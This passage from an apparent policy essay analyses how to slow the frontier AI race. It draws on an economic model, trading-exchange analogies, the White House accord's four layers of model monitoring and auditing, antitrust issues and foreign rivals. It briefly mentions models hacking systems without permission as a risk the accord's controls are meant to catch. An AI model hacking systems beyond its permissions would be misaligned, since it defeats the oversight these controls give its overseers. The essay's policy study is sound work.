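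Selling a single licence to do frontier research would remove the contest. With one lab, only the 0.25 percent for discounting remains in Gan's formula, so a monopolist would choose the pace set by the common rule even without the rule. But it could also charge customers whatever it liked, and whoever awarded the licence would be choosing the industry's winner.

### Publishing every finding

The few trading firms with private microwave links lost their advantage once anyone could buy the same data. If AI labs published every capability finding immediately, no lab could get ahead of the others either.

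Gan shows that complete publication would slow three racing labs to the pace of the common rule. Suppose one lab does enough extra research to finish a month sooner on its own:

| | Findings stay private | Labs publish everything at once |
|---|---|---|
| Who finishes sooner | That lab, by a month | All three labs, by a third of a month |
| What the lab gains from being paid sooner | 0.25% | 0.08% |
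| What it gains in the contest | 2.50% | Nothing |
| Danger the research adds | The same | The same |

The lab now gains so little from extra research that it stops at the level the three labs would choose together. Its research share falls to 0.06 percent, the same as under the common rule, because publication removes both the contest and the hazard externality.

These results depend on complete and immediate publication. A lab that publishes three months late has a three-month head start, and one that withholds some research can still hope to win. Knowledge already leaks between labs within months, and they are still racing. Each lab would gain by withholding its best ideas, so somebody would have to force the labs to publish and check that they did.

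Published findings would also reach foreign labs, which Gan notes but leaves out of his calculation, and people who want to misuse AI. Letting more traders see the Chicago futures price harmed nobody, but attackers could use a published method for making models better at finding security flaws, and nobody could withdraw it. The remedy also works by taking away the reward for research. Governments grant patents because they worry that inventors who can't keep any advantage will invent too little, and a research share of 0.06 percent would give customers almost nothing new.

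Sharing only safety findings avoids most of these problems, and Amodei has long hoped that rivals would adopt each other's safety methods. But labs may use some of the extra safety to go faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 percent more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if labs kept the same speed. Instead, they raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent and the chance falls only to 66 percent, so the faster race cancels about a quarter of the benefit.

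### A common limit on research

If trading firms agreed not to buy speed, they would keep the £9 and investors would pay as much as before. A common rule on AI labs' research shares is different because speed itself creates the danger, so outsiders benefit when every lab slows down.

Under the version of the rule that delays the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months, customers would wait longer for better models but have nearly twice as much computing to run existing ones. Labs would spend 7.7 percent of their computing on capability research and 5 percent on safety, leaving 87 percent for customers, compared with 45 percent in the race.

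The difficulty is that each lab could gain by breaking the rule. With Gan's baseline numbers, the length of the takeoff in months depends on the research share, in percent, as follows:

months = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(50 / research share))

A lab that spends 7.7 percent of its computing on research would finish in 30 months. If it secretly doubled that share to 15.4 percent, it would finish in about 25 months, and its chance of winning the prize would rise from 33 to about 42 percent. It would only have to move a thirteenth of its computing from customers to research, and an inspector would have to notice that shift in a data centre whose total power use hadn't changed.

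A common rule therefore needs an enforcer as well as inspectors. Gan concluded that a voluntary pledge on speed wouldn't hold, even though all three labs would be better off if it did.

### Who could play the part of the exchange?

An exchange can change the rules of its race because every order passes through its computers. Frontier AI research happens in many places, but nearly all of it needs large numbers of advanced chips, so chip makers and cloud companies are the closest equivalent to an exchange. A cloud company can measure how much computing a lab rents, but may not know what the lab does with it.

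Companies that rent computing to AI developers earn money from the race, as exchanges do in trading. Anthropic alone has committed to about $800 billion of future computing, and some of its suppliers, such as Google, also build models that compete with Anthropic's.

Chip companies would resist some limits more than others. Permits that restricted total computing would directly reduce chip sales. A limit on the share of computing that labs use for research would not, at least in Gan's model, where computing power keeps growing regardless of what labs do and the limit only moves some of it from research to serving customers. In practice, though, labs might order fewer chips if they expected their models to improve more slowly.

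Governments can bind every lab within their borders, but they may want speed as well. On 29 September 2026, President Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies at the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms of the meeting as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Trump supported rapidly expanding data centres despite local residents' concerns, and planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety.

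A few days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred term for artificial intelligence, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Its other members include the vice president and the Treasury secretary. Clayton chaired the SEC when it halted the Chicago Stock Exchange's speed bump and refused Cboe's, so he has already dealt with companies that wanted to change the rules of a race.

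In July, Demis Hassabis proposed a self-regulatory body for AI labs, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves under the SEC's supervision. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before deployment. The model is good in principle, because brokers can't simply opt out of their regulator. If an AI body lacked similar legal backing, any lab could leave when the rules became burdensome.

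American states could also act. Rubenstein (2026) argued in *The Myth of Inevitability* that unless Congress acts, states have a political opening and even a moral duty to protect their citizens. A state can set conditions for companies that do business there. A limit on research would be harder for one state to enforce, since a lab could train its models elsewhere, much as traders can send orders to another exchange.

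### The White House accord

At the same meeting, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described its four layers:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into systems without permission.
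2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards. The accord created no new legal requirements, though Trump told reporters that it was morally binding. The text that the companies signed includes the statement that, in time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the companies later agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and set January deadlines for control standards and board reviews.

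Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the accord's self-regulation in many ways a positive step that left other questions unanswered. One of those questions is speed, which the accord doesn't mention. In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race because every lab gains as much from hurrying as before.

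Audits might still make labs do more safety work, and Gan calculated what would happen if every lab had to spend more of its computing on it:

| Computing spent on safety | Research share the racing labs choose | Chance of catastrophe when racing | Chance under a common rule on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 59% | 68% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% | 4% |

In Gan's model, labs race faster as safety improves, because only the danger was holding them back. Spending five times as much on safety still cuts the chance of catastrophe by 21 percentage points, which would be a large achievement for a voluntary agreement. But the accord doesn't require any particular level of safety spending, and the model doesn't include the possibility that an auditor finds a dangerous AI system and the board stops its release.

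The accord might matter more for the monitoring it makes possible. An outside auditor already working inside every signatory could later check how much computing each one uses for research. Similarly, the clock that timestamped each message at the London Stock Exchange didn't slow anybody down, but it made it possible to measure the race.

### Would a joint slowdown be a cartel?

Companies that agree to improve their products more slowly look like a cartel, a group of rivals that limits competition to raise its profits. Customers could lose a lot, because labs that slowed down together could charge a premium for their newest models for longer.

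AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could slow development together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Amodei accepted that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

Antitrust law may leave more room for coordination than the dispute suggests. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes allow collective safety work, with different degrees of protection and oversight. For example, American law has provisions for qualifying joint research and for groups that set technical standards. According to the Justice Department guidance cited by Gan, officials weigh such projects' benefits against their harm to competition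 instead of treating them as automatically illegal. Even so, Gan cites a law firm's view that the accord's regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns, even though those meetings don't concern speed.

Gan would separate agreements on research pace and safety from agreements on prices or output, though he accepts that his model doesn't prove an antitrust exemption harmless. The distinction helps, but where faster research lowers prices, an agreement to slow it also affects prices. A stronger answer to the cartel objection is to let a public body set the limit. Labs that obey a legal limit on research aren't colluding, so they need no exemption. The government could also relax the limit if the danger turned out to be smaller than expected, while a cartel would have a strong incentive to keep it.

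### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Amodei, the most prominent advocate of pacing, runs one of the leading labs. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", but a rival that is behind could reasonably object to letting the leaders keep that advantage. In Gan's model, a common rule preserves the labs' relative positions as long as everyone complies.

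Limiting every lab to the same percentage of its computing for research would still let labs with more computing do research faster. If one lab has four times as much computing as another and both use 10 percent of it for research, the larger lab's research goes twice as fast at a given level of capability. A cap on the amount of research computing would instead constrain the largest labs first and let smaller ones catch up.

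That would address the complaint about incumbents, but it could increase the danger, because labs in Gan's model race harder when there are more of them. So a rule that is fairer to newcomers may need a tighter limit for everybody.

Amodei defends his position with what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which a lab that adopts a responsible practice attracts staff and customers who care about it, and rivals copy the practice to win them back. He said he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

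Among exchanges, by contrast, the prospect of being copied discourages better designs. The difference may be how much a rival gives up by copying. AI companies can copy embedded evaluators without losing much speed, which may be why OpenAI followed Anthropic within weeks. Slowing their research would lose them the race, so good publicity is less likely to persuade them to do it. Amodei also acknowledged that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead accelerates the whole field.

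His evidence for the Race to the Top is his account of his own company. Nobody outside Anthropic has measured how often a safety practice spread because recruits or customers asked for it, or how much Anthropic's attempts to stay ahead sped up its rivals.

The dispute over IEX Options suggests one way to limit self-serving rules. The court accepted special protection for market makers partly because they had a duty to keep quoting prices. Similarly, a government that let leading labs coordinate could impose a duty on them in return, such as publishing the auditors' findings, which the accord doesn't require.

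### Rivals outside the agreement

A slowdown among trading firms would fail if one outsider kept paying for more speed. In AI, the outsider might be in another country. American labs could then slow down safely only for about as long as their lead over that outsider lasted.

With Gan's numbers, a short lead is worth something but not a great deal:

| Common research share | Delay compared with racing | Chance of catastrophe |
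|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 months | 66% |
| 10% | 10 months | 52% |
| 7.7% | 12 months | 47% |
| 5% | 15 months | 40% |
| 0.06% | 51 months | 6% |

The table counts only the danger from labs that follow the rule. An outside lab that caught up and raced ahead would add its own danger. If American labs lead foreign labs by between four months, the time DeepSeek took to match o1, and a year, a rule that covered only American labs could remove at most about a third of the danger in the model before a rival caught up.

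Amodei thought that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. To keep a lead long enough to allow that delay, he wants the United States to maintain its export controls on advanced chips to China while seeking China's cooperation on safety. These aims conflict, since China has less reason to accept a limit from a country that is trying to hold it back. But without the controls, American labs would have less room to slow down, and a government that expects to lose its lead is unlikely to agree to any limit.

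Some campaigners want to start with an international agreement. *AISN #83*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, describes the launch of Team Human, a public movement that demands such an agreement to slow AI down (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

After President Xi's state visit in September, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. By 2 October, however, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Each country could use a hotline to learn that something has gone wrong in the other, but not how fast the other's labs are moving. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, competitors need to know how fast their rivals are moving before they can safely slow down.
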